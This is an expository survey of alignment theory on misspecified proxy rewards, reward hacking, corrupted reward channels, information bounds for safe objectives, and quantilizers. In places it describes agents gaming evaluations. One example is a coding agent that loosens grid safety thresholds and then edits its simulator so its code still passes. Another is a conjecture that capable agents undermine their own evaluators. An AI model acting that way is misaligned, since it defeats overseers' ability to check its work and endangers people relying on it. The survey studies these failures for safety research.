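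Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail. It is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee any loss when the floors are high, and too strong, because it excludes every goal that has a worst possible value. For example, an S-shaped function can map the total of happiness and beauty into the range from 0 to 1. The new goal ranks all states as before, and maximizing happiness alone leads to the same bad state, but the condition now fails.

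Neth proposes two replacement conditions that depend less on the numerical scale of the goal. Under Minimal Balance, every feasible state with the highest goal value has some unmentioned attribute above its floor. Theorem 1 then implies that a process settling on a maximum of the proxy does not end at the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, some unmentioned attribute is above its floor in the starting state, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. The process then ends in a worse state than it started in.

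Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. In the recommender, a state with no well-being can still reach a total of 17.3, above the initial 16, and so can a state with no diversity. Actual Balance therefore fails, yet maximizing ad revenue and engagement quality still lowers the total to 14.1 because it removes both well-being and diversity. A condition about losing all the unmentioned attributes at once would cover this case.

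### What the assumptions contribute

A conference reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper wrote that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work". One of these assumptions is that every attribute competes for the same resources. Suppose instead that ad revenue and engagement quality share a budget of 50, while diversity and well-being share a separate budget of 98. Maximizing the proxy then raises ad revenue and engagement quality to 5 each, and cutting diversity or well-being wouldn't raise the proxy further. If the robot leaves those two alone, the goal rises from 16 to 24.

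Another assumption is that increasing a mentioned attribute always raises the proxy. A designer could cap the proxy at 10, so that the robot gains nothing by going further. The robot could then stop with all four attributes at 5, for a goal value of 20. But it could also stop with ad revenue at 10 and everything else at 0, for a goal value of 10, because both states reach the cap and the model doesn't determine which one the robot picks.

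The theorems also apply only when the optimization runs to completion. Neth points out that they give no rate of convergence, so they don't show what happens if the optimization stops early.

### Listing everything, with the wrong weights

Including every attribute in a proxy may not prevent these problems if the proxy trades the attributes off at the wrong rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies of this kind that rise with everything people value. They assume that the feasible set is bounded and prove that every point on its Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling, is the unique maximum of some such proxy. Optimizing such a proxy can therefore lead to the worst point on the frontier.

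In the recommender, the goal's value is 10 at the worst point, where one attribute is at 10 and the others are at 0. A proxy that weights ad revenue 100 times as heavily as each other attribute ends near that point, with a goal value of 10.3. This is worse than the 14.1 from a proxy that leaves out diversity and well-being. A proxy that weights ad revenue only twice as heavily as each other attribute ends at 18.9, close to the best possible 20.

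Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Marklund and colleagues instead ask how much information about the goal a proxy must contain.

### Limiting side effects and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. In one, the robot must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, and the proxy is the true goal with those values filled in, so any rise in the proxy is an equal rise in the goal. In the recommender, this prevents the loss but also rules out any gain. Diversity and well-being each stay at 7 and together use 98 of the 100 units of resources, and ad revenue and engagement quality are already as good as they can be with the other 2.

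Holding attributes constant can also be undesirable. Another reviewer gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. The robot would have to keep cutting the tree back.

In the other remedy, a human checks on the robot at regular intervals and can change the proxy or switch the robot off. This alone is not enough, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the human can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces attributes the proxy leaves out only to free resources for those it includes.

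The human then needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is roughly how much the goal gains per unit of resources spent on that attribute:

$$\text{sensitivity of } i=\frac{\partial G/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

In the recommender, attribute i's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so it starts at 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Theorem 3 shows that if the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, any small enough efficient change that raises the proxy also raises the goal. The designers' original proxy is therefore the right one to start with. It stops being the right one when all four attributes reach 5 and their sensitivities are equal, so the human has to stop the robot there.

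Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. The human puts only the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds the others constant. In the recommender, the robot might first trade diversity for ad revenue until both are 5, which raises the goal from 16 to 18. Doing the same with well-being and engagement quality would then raise it to 20.

These guarantees require that the human react faster than the robot changes the world, that the robot not interfere with updates, and that the human know the sensitivities, which depend on the true goal. A reviewer observed that designers who knew the true goal could use it as the reward. Neth adds that the attributes people leave out are often the ones they can't measure, so it is unclear how anyone would include them later or check that they stay constant. The remedies are most plausible where people can't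 write down the whole goal but can tell which of its parts has become scarce.

### The same problem with employees

Economists had already studied this problem between a principal, who delegates work, and an agent, who does it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with the controversy over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach the basic skills tested. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher gave students test answers to get a better performance rating.

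Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it can be best to offer no performance pay at all, even when part of the work is easy to measure. Suppose, for example, that a home contractor is happy to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the hours are spent. The homeowner can measure whether the work is on time but not how much attention goes to detail, and the job is worthless if none does. Under a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to divide the day as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed means that each hour spent on detail costs the contractor money, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed and the job is worthless. This argument doesn't depend on the contractor's attitude to risk, which earlier theories had used to explain weak incentives.

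The result is less extreme if the two tasks compete only partly. When the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, and the agent puts some effort into both, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction is how much effort on the unmeasured task falls for each unit added to the measured one, and it comes from the agent's cost of effort. If both tasks are worth 1 and the fraction is one half, the best rate is 0.5. If effort on one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the best rate is above 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that all attributes compete, which excludes this favourable case.

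Employers can use weak incentives because people do some work without a bonus. Weak incentives don't work on a perfect maximizer, because halving every reward doesn't change which state has the highest total. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other suggestions carry over more easily. An employer can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one, much as the first remedy above restricts side effects. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for one kind of work doesn't draw effort away from the other.

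### Contracts with missing terms

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because people fail to foresee some circumstances, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward designers face similar limits, including engineering costs and qualities that no known method can teach a system to recognize. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

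One economic solution to incomplete contracts is to sell the business to the agent, who then has an interest in everything that affects its value. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the equivalent for a robot is to give it the true human utility function, which brings back the original problem. A partial version may still help. Designers could, for example, reward a photo-tagging system for the social network's wider success as well as for its tags, so that an offensive tag would count against it.

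Human contracts also work better than their wording suggests. A worker paid per box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that appears in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Law and custom supply an implied term, and the worker could lose money or reputation by breaking the vase. A robot with the same reward per box has no such term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need to draw on norms outside the reward function. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls their paper mostly conceptual and instead formulates the choice of reward as an optimization problem between a principal and an agent.

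### Effort and incomplete evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems in general. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of a task has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited resources.
- When an agent can combine tools, pairs of tools create further dimensions of quality.

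The agent divides its effort among the N dimensions, with diminishing returns on each. The principal gives dimension i a weight of wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards K of the dimensions with weights rᵢ. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the principal's goal, drives the agent. The main result, Proposition 1, is that the agent never puts more effort into an unevaluated dimension than the principal would want. If the agent and the principal would both give every dimension some effort, the agent puts strictly less into the unevaluated ones than the principal would want, and overall quality is lower than it could be.

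Suppose accuracy and clarity each have weight 1 in the true objective for an assistant's answers, but the evaluation covers only accuracy, also with weight 1. The agent has 100 units of effort, and quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. Spending 50 on each is ideal and gives a total quality of 14.1. If λ is 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5, and it spends 80 on accuracy and 20 on clarity, for a total of 13.4. If λ is 0.9, clarity gets only about 1 unit, and the total is 10.9. As λ approaches 1, clarity falls to its minimum, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1.

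Wang and Huang say that the result holds for any alignment method or evaluation architecture, but it depends on the formula for the agent's weights as well as on the axioms. If quality consists of accuracy and clarity, an evaluation that only reports their sum has one dimension while quality has two, so it satisfies the axiom of finite evaluation. Yet an agent that maximized this sum would divide its effort ideally. Having fewer dimensions than quality is therefore not enough to cause distortion, and the evaluation must also weight the dimensions wrongly or leave some out.

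Wang and Huang also propose an index, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the principal's, and say that an evaluated dimension gets too much effort when the index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. The example contradicts this. If the evaluation's weight on accuracy is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the index for accuracy is 0.95, but accuracy gets about 78 units instead of the ideal 50. Whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions, because they all share one budget.

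Wang and Huang's next result concerns agents with many tools. Suppose each tool adds one dimension of quality, a fifth of all pairs of tools add one more, and evaluators can check two dimensions per tool. With 10 tools there are 19 dimensions, and the evaluators can check them all. With 100 tools there are 1,090, and they can check 18%. With 1,000 tools they can check about 2%. As tools are added, the share they can check tends to zero unless their budget grows as fast as the number of pairs. Wang and Huang infer that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit, but this doesn't follow from the falling share, since the unchecked dimensions might matter very little.

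In the results so far, the agent's behaviour has no effect on the evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will start to use part of its resources to make its work harder to evaluate. At low capability, more effort on the task brings large returns. These returns diminish as resources grow, so at some point the agent may gain more by weakening the evaluation. They also conjecture a "capability trap", a range in which a more capable agent leaves the principal worse off.

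They present both ideas as conjectures, not theorems. The argument assumes that evaluation coverage stays the same or shrinks as agents become more capable, which they call plausible but not undeniable. They also do not prove that the net benefit of manipulation keeps rising with capability. Without that proof, an agent that manipulates its evaluation at one level of capability might stop at a higher one.

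## How much information a safe objective needs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy always rises with the attributes it includes, but a designer may not be able to guarantee even that. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed reward may be wrong in some states, without anyone knowing which. Every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and a corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one. The model covers faulty sensors, software bugs, misread human behaviour and reward tampering. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reading.

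They measure an agent by its regret, which is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows the truth. Suppose that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Their Theorem 11 then gives, for any policy π,

$$\max_{\mu}\,\text{Reg}(\mu,\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi'}\max_{\mu}\,\text{Reg}(\mu,\pi')$$

where μ ranges over the possible worlds and π′ over all policies. In other words, no policy can reduce the worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy.

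Suppose the robot can stand in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or in the kitchen, where it observes 0. Both readings may be right, or both may be reversed. A robot that spends a fraction p of its time in the shower has an average regret of 1 − p if the readings are right and p if they are reversed, so its worst-case regret is at least ½. Splitting its time evenly achieves this minimum, while staying in one room risks a regret of 1.

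The proof pairs every world with another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore acts the same way in both worlds. Its regrets in the two worlds add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one is half the gap or more. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related theorem without a corruption function. If the set of possible true rewards is rich enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value under some reward in the set.

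Everitt and colleagues don't find their result surprising, since unlimited corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. The theorem is useful because it shows that a designer has to assume something about the errors.

### Assumptions that help

Suppose that at most q states are corrupt and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Suppose also that good states are common, meaning that for every δ, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ. Even under these assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can do badly. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with n states, only two of them corrupt, in which such an agent has a long-run average regret of 1 − 1/n, or 0.9995 with 2,000 states.

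A Bayesian agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward does equally badly under almost any prior. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best, but the same observations could come from a world where that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest.

One solution is to let the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is worth anything. If the agent can check each state from a place known to be free of corruption, or take a majority vote of checks from more than 2q places, it can learn the true reward function, and its average regret goes to zero. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't meet this condition, because the agent learns a state's reward only by being there and has no other observations that could expose a corrupt reward.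 The solution assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, so it wouldn't help with a supervisor who overrates showers everywhere.

The other escape is quantilization. With 2,000 states and at most two corrupt, the agent picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least 0.968. At least 60 or so states qualify, so the chosen state is probably uncorrupted, and the average regret is at most 0.06. Other kinds of randomness may not work. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a true reward of almost 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward but a true reward of 0. An agent that randomizes over actions will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while one that randomizes over the two states has an even chance of avoiding it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that agents can rarely stay in a state of their choice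 outside toy problems, and they offer their more general quantilizer for theoretical purposes only.

### Two baselines and a definition of catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues ask how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must carry to be safe. Their agent is the perfect maximizer described earlier, and the designer must set its proxy reward for outcomes before it learns how the environment works.

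They compare this agent with two uninformed ones. Suppose a panel has 100 unlabelled buttons, each of which lights a lamp in one of 11 colours. The designer wants one colour, which scores 1, and the others score 0. Earlier users have wired 90 buttons to the designer's colour and one to each of the other ten. An agent that presses a button at random scores 0.9 on average. An agent that knows the wiring can light any colour, so if it maximizes an arbitrary ranking of colours, it scores only 1/11 on average, or about 0.09. Knowing the wiring makes the result worse because the agent no longer benefits from most buttons being good.

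The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without information. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward from fully optimizing a reward function chosen without information, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward under that optimization. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold, V†, between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and call expected performance below it catastrophic. For the panel, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.9.

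In their example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network as its policy falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

### The theorem and its proof in a simple case

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome. Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are independent of which outcome distributions the agent can attain. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

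$$I(G;M)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D\!\left(V^\dagger\,\Big\|\,\bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

$$D(a\,\|\,b)=a\log_2\frac ab+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

I(G;M) is the mutual information between true and proxy reward, the average number of bits that one provides about the other. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case. In a version with illustrative numbers, each outcome is safe (worth 1) with probability 0.01 and otherwise worth 0, and each has one of a million labels, assigned at random. Only outcomes with one particular label will be attainable, and the designer must choose the proxy before anyone knows which label it is.

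The agent will take the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest. The proxy therefore has to contain a good pick for every label, a million picks in all. To reach a value of 0.5, the picks must be safe half the time on average, although a random pick is safe only 1% of the time. A pick that is safe with probability v carries at least D(v‖0.01) bits about the rewards under its label. Rewards under different labels are independent, so these bits add up. Because D is convex, the cheapest way to average 0.5 is to make every pick equally reliable. The total is at least

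$$1{,}000{,}000\times D(0.5\,\|\,0.01)\approx 2.3\text{ million bits}$$

or about 290 kilobytes. If the designer knew the label in advance, the bound would be only 2.3 bits. Most of the information goes into a contingency plan for labels that never matter.

The general theorem gives a slightly weaker bound here. It adds half a standard deviation to the baseline term, which raises that term from 0.01 to 0.06 and lowers the bound to 1.1 million bits.

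Although 290 kilobytes is a small file, that much information about preferences can be hard to collect. If the designer conveys preferences by choosing between pairs of outcomes, and the selection of pairs reveals nothing about them, each choice supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need to make at least 2.3 million choices. Meeting the bound is necessary but does not guarantee a safe objective, since a proxy can contain millions of bits about the wrong outcomes.

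### Kilobytes or terabytes

For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues treat an outcome as a whole future record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. A contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, so they conclude that the designer would have to specify millions or billions of terabytes.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a small baseline term b, the bound is close to (½ log₂(1/b) − 1)/p. The table shows how it varies with b and p.

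| Baseline term b | Highest attainability p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 bits |
| 0.01 | One in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | One in a million | 21 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | One in a billion | 21 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion | One in a million | A million terabytes |

The baseline term matters only through its logarithm, so it must be extremely small before each pick requires a terabyte of information. Long outcome descriptions alone don't make the requirement that large. If one outcome in 100 is safe, singling out a safe one takes about 6.6 bits, even if describing it in full takes terabytes.

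Safe outcomes could be that rare if the list of outcomes includes every possible string of data, most of which are noise. But the theorem assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to its reward, so the outcomes a real power grid can produce would then have to be no better, on average, than noise.

Very low attainability could also produce an enormous bound. Suppose the record includes 100 fair coin flips that the agent can't influence. The agent then can't attain any exact record with probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and even with a baseline term of 0.01 the bound is about 3 × 10³⁰ bits. This figure assumes that two records differing in one irrelevant coin flip have unrelated rewards.

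### When similar outcomes have similar value

Theorem 2 relaxes that assumption. It divides outcomes into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same true reward and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but p is now the highest attainability of any group. If all the records that differ only in coin flips form one group, and the agent can always reach that group, p is 1 and the bound falls from 3 × 10³⁰ bits to 2.3 bits.

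Marklund and colleagues think generalization is unlikely to help this much. They consider environments where each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and suggest that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. If one outcome in a group is attainable exactly when all the others are, the group is no easier to reach than any of its members. The coin flips are a counterexample even if the environment has fixed them in advance, because only the records with the actual flips are then attainable. The group is therefore far easier to reach than any one record. The size of the bound in practice depends on how many situations the agent might face that differ in ways people care about, and neither theorem estimates that number.

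Theorem 2 also assumes that the groups are independent, so learning about one group gives no information about another. Real preferences might follow rules that connect many groups. For example, if the designer's true reward were one of 1,000 known candidates, ten bits would identify it exactly, however low the attainability of each outcome. The independence assumption excludes this case. The theorem therefore doesn't show that human preferences are too complex to specify, because it assumes a strong form of that complexity and derives how much information a safe objective would then need.

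### Testing the other assumptions

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's assumption that rewards are unrelated to what is attainable conflicts with their later argument, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), that the state of the world usually carries information about what people want. People have improved their surroundings and will go on doing so, and they evolved to need what was already there, such as oxygen. If so, a short instruction to leave things roughly as they are could be fairly safe, because most of the information would come from the world and little from the designer. An agent following that instruction might not be very useful, but the theorem's standard of safety requires only that it stay above the threshold.

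The results also assume that the agent knows the environment exactly and is an exact maximizer, while the designer has to choose the proxy without using that knowledge. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines", but this does not extend to every system trained on such an objective. They note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with frozen parameters, which doesn't explicitly optimize an objective when in use. They leave open when such systems are safe.

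Finally, the theorem assumes that the objective depends only on outcomes. In one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, a coding agent that manages an energy grid gets a reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that evaluate actions directly, such as imitating human operators or following a rule against changing the simulator. They defend this restriction by arguing that much of the promise of superintelligence lies in goals such as curing cancer, which a designer can reward without knowing how to achieve them.

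### A revised baseline

In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues reject the baseline of optimizing an unrelated reward, which they had used in an early version of the first. Whether it represents a catastrophe depends on what such an agent would achieve in a given environment, and this isn't obvious. Their new definition uses the value if nobody deploys an agent, V∅, and an "orthogonal value", V⊥. The orthogonal value is the expected true reward of a course of events that is independent of the designer's preferences and comes from the distribution with the shortest computer program. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

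$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}$$

In the grid example, human activity gradually moves the state towards a target, so V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0. A value of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. The new scale distinguishes harm caused by indifference from harm caused by malice. In the building game Minecraft, for example, filling every cell of the world at random would destroy a city that players had built, but would be very unlikely to build one they hated.

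The change does not affect the value term in Theorem 1. Under that theorem's assumptions, every outcome has the same expected reward, so any choice that ignores the designer's preferences has the same value, whether an optimizer or a random draw makes it. But the new definition makes it easier to define a catastrophe when those assumptions fail.

Outside researchers do not seem to have published a direct reply to the information theorem. Cross and colleagues study the related question of how accurate a proxy must be. In their finite model, values lie between 0 and 1, and the designer can guarantee only that the proxy is exactly right in all but a certain share of states. If no state has a true value of 1, an error in one state is enough to allow the worst outcome. In their example, a railway agent correctly values three of the four switch settings but assigns a value of 1 to the fourth, which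 causes a crash. If some states do have a true value of 1, a catastrophic proxy needs more errors, because it must also undervalue every one of those states.

This result shows that a proxy with a good accuracy score can be disastrous, but not that most such proxies are. Theorem 1 is stronger in this respect because, under its assumptions, every proxy with too little information falls below the threshold on average.

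### Limited optimization and continued learning

A proxy with too little information to be safe for a perfect maximizer can still help a weaker optimizer. Marklund and colleagues start with an equal mixture of the policies that are best for someone with no information. The agent then maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from this mixture, where λ is one possible measure of optimization pressure. As with the KL penalty for language models, this multiplies each policy's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(λJ), where J is the policy's expected proxy reward.

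Theorem 3 assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. Under these assumptions, for any limit on the information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive λ for which the agent does better than V₀. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law.

The proof uses a proxy that adds independent noise to a multiple of the true reward, with the multiple small enough to keep the information below the limit. It then shows that, as λ rises from zero, expected true reward initially rises at a rate proportional to how much the starting policies vary in true value, so a little pressure must help.

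The button panel example shows both the gain and the later loss. Suppose the proxy gives 1 to a single colour, which is the designer's colour half the time and otherwise one of the other ten at random. This proxy carries about 0.8 bits of information about the designer's colour. The agent starts by pressing all buttons with equal probability, then scales up the weight of every button that lights the proxy's colour.

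| Weight multiplier, e^λ | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 (no optimization) | 0.90 |
| 3.5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0.50 |

Mild pressure helps because a correct proxy shifts weight away from the ten bad buttons, while a wrong one raises the weight of only one button. Under strong pressure, that one button is enough to ruin the result. The gain can be very small. If the proxy is right only 20% of the time, the best achievable value is about 0.903. The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. A proxy that tends to favour the wrong colours could do harm at any pressure. A designer who can't see the true reward also has no obvious way to find the peak.

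Limiting the agent also limits what it can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest that it keep learning preferences after deployment. The designer can give feedback on what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want.

In the toy case, once the agent knows which label is attainable, it needs a good pick for that label only, so asking could reduce the requirement from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. But the agent must ask before it acts, and the designer must be able to judge an outcome that hasn't happened yet. The answers must also reach the agent intact. Everitt and colleagues raised this problem, since asking helps only if the agent can ask from somewhere the feedback isn't corrupt, or from enough places that correct answers outnumber the errors. Marklund and colleagues have not yet proved when continued learning prevents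 catastrophe.

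## How optimization strength is measured and why the choice of optimizer matters

There are at least six measures of how hard a process optimizes. One is temperature, and Marklund and colleagues' λ is the inverse of a temperature.

- The fraction selected, q, is the share of options that pass in the threshold model. A smaller q means stronger optimization.
- In best-of-n sampling, the optimizer draws n options from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
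- KL divergence from the reference distribution is the third measure. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits.
- Temperature, β, is the weight on the KL penalty for a softened maximizer, which reweights options by e^(M/β). As β falls towards zero, the softened maximizer approaches a perfect one.
- Training steps count how many times a learning process has updated the system.
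- Bits of optimization power come from *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008). They are −log₂ of the probability that a random option would rank at least as high as the one achieved.

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes counts as two bits. The paper offers a candidate formula meant to include the size of the differences, but adding a terrible outcome that never happens can drastically change the formula's value.

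The measure also needs a default distribution, which describes what would happen without an optimizer. One commenter pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the right default "is the entire problem, basically".

Bits of optimization power don't measure effort either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that finding the highest of many peaks should count for more than climbing a single hill, even if a random point is equally unlikely to match either result. Yudkowsky replied that the difference is one of effort, which depends on the kind of search. Manheim's *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* makes the converse point that a long search may just be inefficient. The post also quotes Garrabrant, who tends to treat n bits of optimization as the best of 2ⁿ random samples but considers this a poor model of most optimization.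 Gradient descent, for example, never compares 2ⁿ options.

### Best-of-n and its KL divergence

For best-of-n, there is a formula for the KL divergence. Let u be the share of the reference distribution that scores below a given option. For a random option, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n options has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its rank has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Therefore

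$$KL=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n samples. For n = 100, the result is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats.

The formula is exact when scores vary continuously, so that ties have probability zero. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is otherwise only an upper bound, although many earlier papers had treated it as an equality. If the options are the two sides of a fair coin and heads scores higher, best-of-n can at most make heads certain, so the true KL never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), while the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when every option is rare. If no option has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 100 is at most 0.02. The formula is therefore reasonable for long texts but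 can be badly wrong for yes-or-no answers.

The result also depends on which divergence one uses. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives formulas for several. The KL divergence in the reverse direction, from the reference distribution to the best-of-n distribution, is n − 1 − ln n, which is about 94 for n = 100.

Other methods can have the same KL as best-of-100 but reach different scores. The table assumes that proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution.

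| Method | Setting | KL | Average proxy score | Largest increase in any option's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick from the top fraction | Top 2.7% | 3.62 | 2.31 | 37 times |
| Best-of-n | n = 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 100 times |
| Softened maximizer | Temperature 0.37 | 3.62 | 2.69 | No limit |

The softened maximizer reaches the highest average score at a given KL because it is the solution to that optimization problem. Best-of-n is also a softened maximizer, but of a different score, ln u, at a temperature of 1/(n − 1), because the factor uⁿ⁻¹ equals e^((n−1) ln u). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same density for a general space of outputs and studies how close the two methods are.

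A temperature means little without the proxy's units, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature. Yudkowsky's optimization power differs from KL even when both are measured in bits. Best-of-100 averages 7.5 bits of optimization power but has a KL of only 5.2 bits, and a random pick averages 1.4 bits with a KL of zero.

### The same KL and proxy score with different true values

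Suppose 80% of schools give ordinary lessons, 10% add tutoring and 10% add drill. Tutoring and drill raise marks equally, but drill makes students learn less. Two learning processes then change how common each practice is.

| | Proxy M | Goal G | Reference | First learner | Second learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lessons | 5 | 5 | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Tutoring | 8 | 8 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
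| Drill | 8 | 3 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Average proxy | | | 5.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Average goal | | | 5.1 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| KL | | | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The two learners have the same KL, the same average marks and the same number of bits of optimization power over marks, but the first raises learning by 1.2 and the second lowers it by 0.8.

Best-of-n, the threshold model and the softened maximizer would produce neither result. They depend only on the score, so they keep tutoring and drill equally common. To reach average marks of 6.8, they would give each 30% of the total, with a KL of 0.38 and average learning of 5.3. A real learner may favour one of two options with the same score because it is easier to reach.

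### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how much more likely optimization can make any action. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It starts with a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one, and samples from the top fraction q of γ, ranked by expected proxy score. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from sampling the top 10% is at most 10 times that of sampling from γ, and for the top 1% it is at most 100 times.

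The proof is short. An action in the top fraction has its probability multiplied by 1/q, and other actions drop to zero. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) The quantilizer's probability p(a) for any action a is therefore at most γ(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm the action does, and no harm is negative, then

$$\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The proxy doesn't appear in the inequality, so the limit holds however bad the proxy is. Quantilization also gives the highest expected proxy score of any method that never multiplies an action's probability by more than 1/q, because it multiplies the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions by the full 1/q.

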